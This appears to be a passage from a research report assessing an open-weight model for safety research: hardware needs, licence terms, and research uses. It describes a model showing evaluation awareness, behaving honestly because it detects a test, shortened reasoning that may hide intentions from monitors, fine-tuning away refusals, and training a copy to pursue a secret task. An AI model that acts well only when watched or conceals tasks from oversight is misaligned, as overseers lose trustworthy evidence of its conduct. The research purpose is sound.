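Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that the model runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers with M5 Ultra chips, which together have up to 1,024 GB of memory. By the memory rule, the weights take 1,632 GB at 16 bits, so they fit only if the user rounds them to 8 bits or fewer. As with Scout on a single H100, a researcher who studies activations would then be studying a slightly altered model.

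The Macs would also be slow for research. Generating each token means reading the 42 billion active parameters, or 42 GB at 8 bits, from memory. At the chip's 1.2 terabytes a second, this takes 0.035 seconds, which limits the model to about 29 tokens a second if the two machines take turns. A million tokens of output would take nearly ten hours. This would be enough for a few hundred careful experiments on one conversation at a time, but far too slow for anything like the 11,648 investigations in AuditBench.

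At 16 bits, the weights fill 21 data-centre cards of 80 GB each before the model processes any text, and training an adapter needs at least that many. Few university groups have such a machine to themselves, so a shared service like NDIF would be the natural way to use the model. Kimi K3 is no easier to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter.

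The mixture-of-experts design makes the model's internals awkward to study, though less so than Maverick's. Arab 48 reports, citing Hugging Face's technical explanation, that each expert layer sends a token to 8 of its 256 experts. If tokens were spread evenly, each expert would see one in 32, compared with one in 128 for Maverick, so training a sparse autoencoder on a single expert would take correspondingly less text.

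### What the Muse Model License allows

Meta's announcement says the licence has "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* adds that academic researchers can use the model without financial limits, and that users may fine-tune it and distil smaller models from it.

The restriction applies to companies that sell access to the model. A business that, with its affiliates, took in more than $20 million over the past 12 months must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before offering the model through an API. Moonshot AI had put the same threshold in its licence for Kimi K3 in July. *Kimi's Tightrope*, by Webster and Xu, calls the figure "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models earns more.

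None of this matters much to a group that runs Spark Open on its own machines. It can train a model organism or an adapter without asking Meta, and it can use the model's answers to train a smaller model that is cheaper to study. Groups that rent the model are more exposed. Seven hosting platforms offered Spark Open on the first day, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, and such companies will mostly be above the threshold. They can serve Spark Open only while they have an agreement with Meta, whereas anyone can host Glimmer or DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models without one.

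Shared academic services are an unclear case. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, in The Indian Express, quotes Moonshot's licence as covering any business that lets third parties run or fine-tune a model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A service such as NDIF exists to give outsiders that kind of control. A large university takes in far more than $20 million a year, so whether the licence covers it would depend on whether it counts as a business. If Meta's terms use similar language, NDIF would be wise to get Meta's written agreement before offering Spark Open.

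Press accounts of the Spark Open licence focus on money, but other terms matter to safety researchers. The Llama 4 terms barred people in the EU and forbade users to remove safety measures, so a group that plans to fine-tune away Spark Open's refusals should first check for similar clauses and for conditions on publishing a modified copy. The company Mixpeek, which lists the model on its site, notes that Spark Open is gated on Hugging Face, so users must complete an access step before downloading it.

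### What the open version adds for safety research

Spark Open differs from the model that Meta sells. Meta gave it extra safety training to make it "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails", in PyTorch's words. Those guardrails are filters and other protections that Meta runs around the hosted model, and they do not come with the weights. Meta reports strong safeguards in every risk category it measured and says the model met its framework's thresholds for release, but it had not published the full evaluation report at launch.

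Researchers who study how well safeguards last can measure how many fine-tuning examples it takes to undo the extra training, and compare that with results for Qwen or Kimi. But findings on Spark Open may not hold for the version in Meta's products. Researchers could compare the two versions' behaviour by API, but they couldn't tell whether the extra training or the guardrails caused any difference.

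Before Meta released the first Muse Spark in April, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined a near-final version and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. The model often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it acts elsewhere. Meta investigated and found initial evidence that this awareness changed the model's behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests, none of them related to hazardous capabilities. It released the model and called for more research.

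From April to October, outsiders could do that research only by sending prompts and reading answers. With Spark Open, they can record activations while the model reads obvious tests and realistic requests, and train a probe to tell the two apart. They can then subtract the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model becomes less honest. The result may not apply to the April model, because Spark Open is two versions newer and has had further safety training. Researchers could also test whether the awareness survived those changes.

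Methods that rely on written reasoning may work less well. Meta trained the first Muse Spark to be correct while penalising it for thinking longer, which amounts to a reward of the form

reward = correctness − *λ* × thinking tokens

where *λ* sets how much each extra token costs. On competition mathematics the model first improved by thinking longer. It then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and after that its answers grew longer again as it improved further. Shorter reasoning is cheaper to serve, but it may also leave out the steps that would reveal a belief or an intention, and Cooney and colleagues depend on seeing those steps. If Meta trained version 1.2 in the same way, their method for checking what a model believes would need testing on Spark Open before anyone relied on it.

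Unlike earlier Llama models, Spark Open writes a separate commentary when it works as an agent, stating what it intends to do before it does it. PyTorch promises that users "can always know what it's doing and why", a strong claim that is easy to test with the weights. A researcher could train a copy to pursue a secret task alongside its ordinary one, as in the agent tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, and count how often the commentary mentions the secret task.
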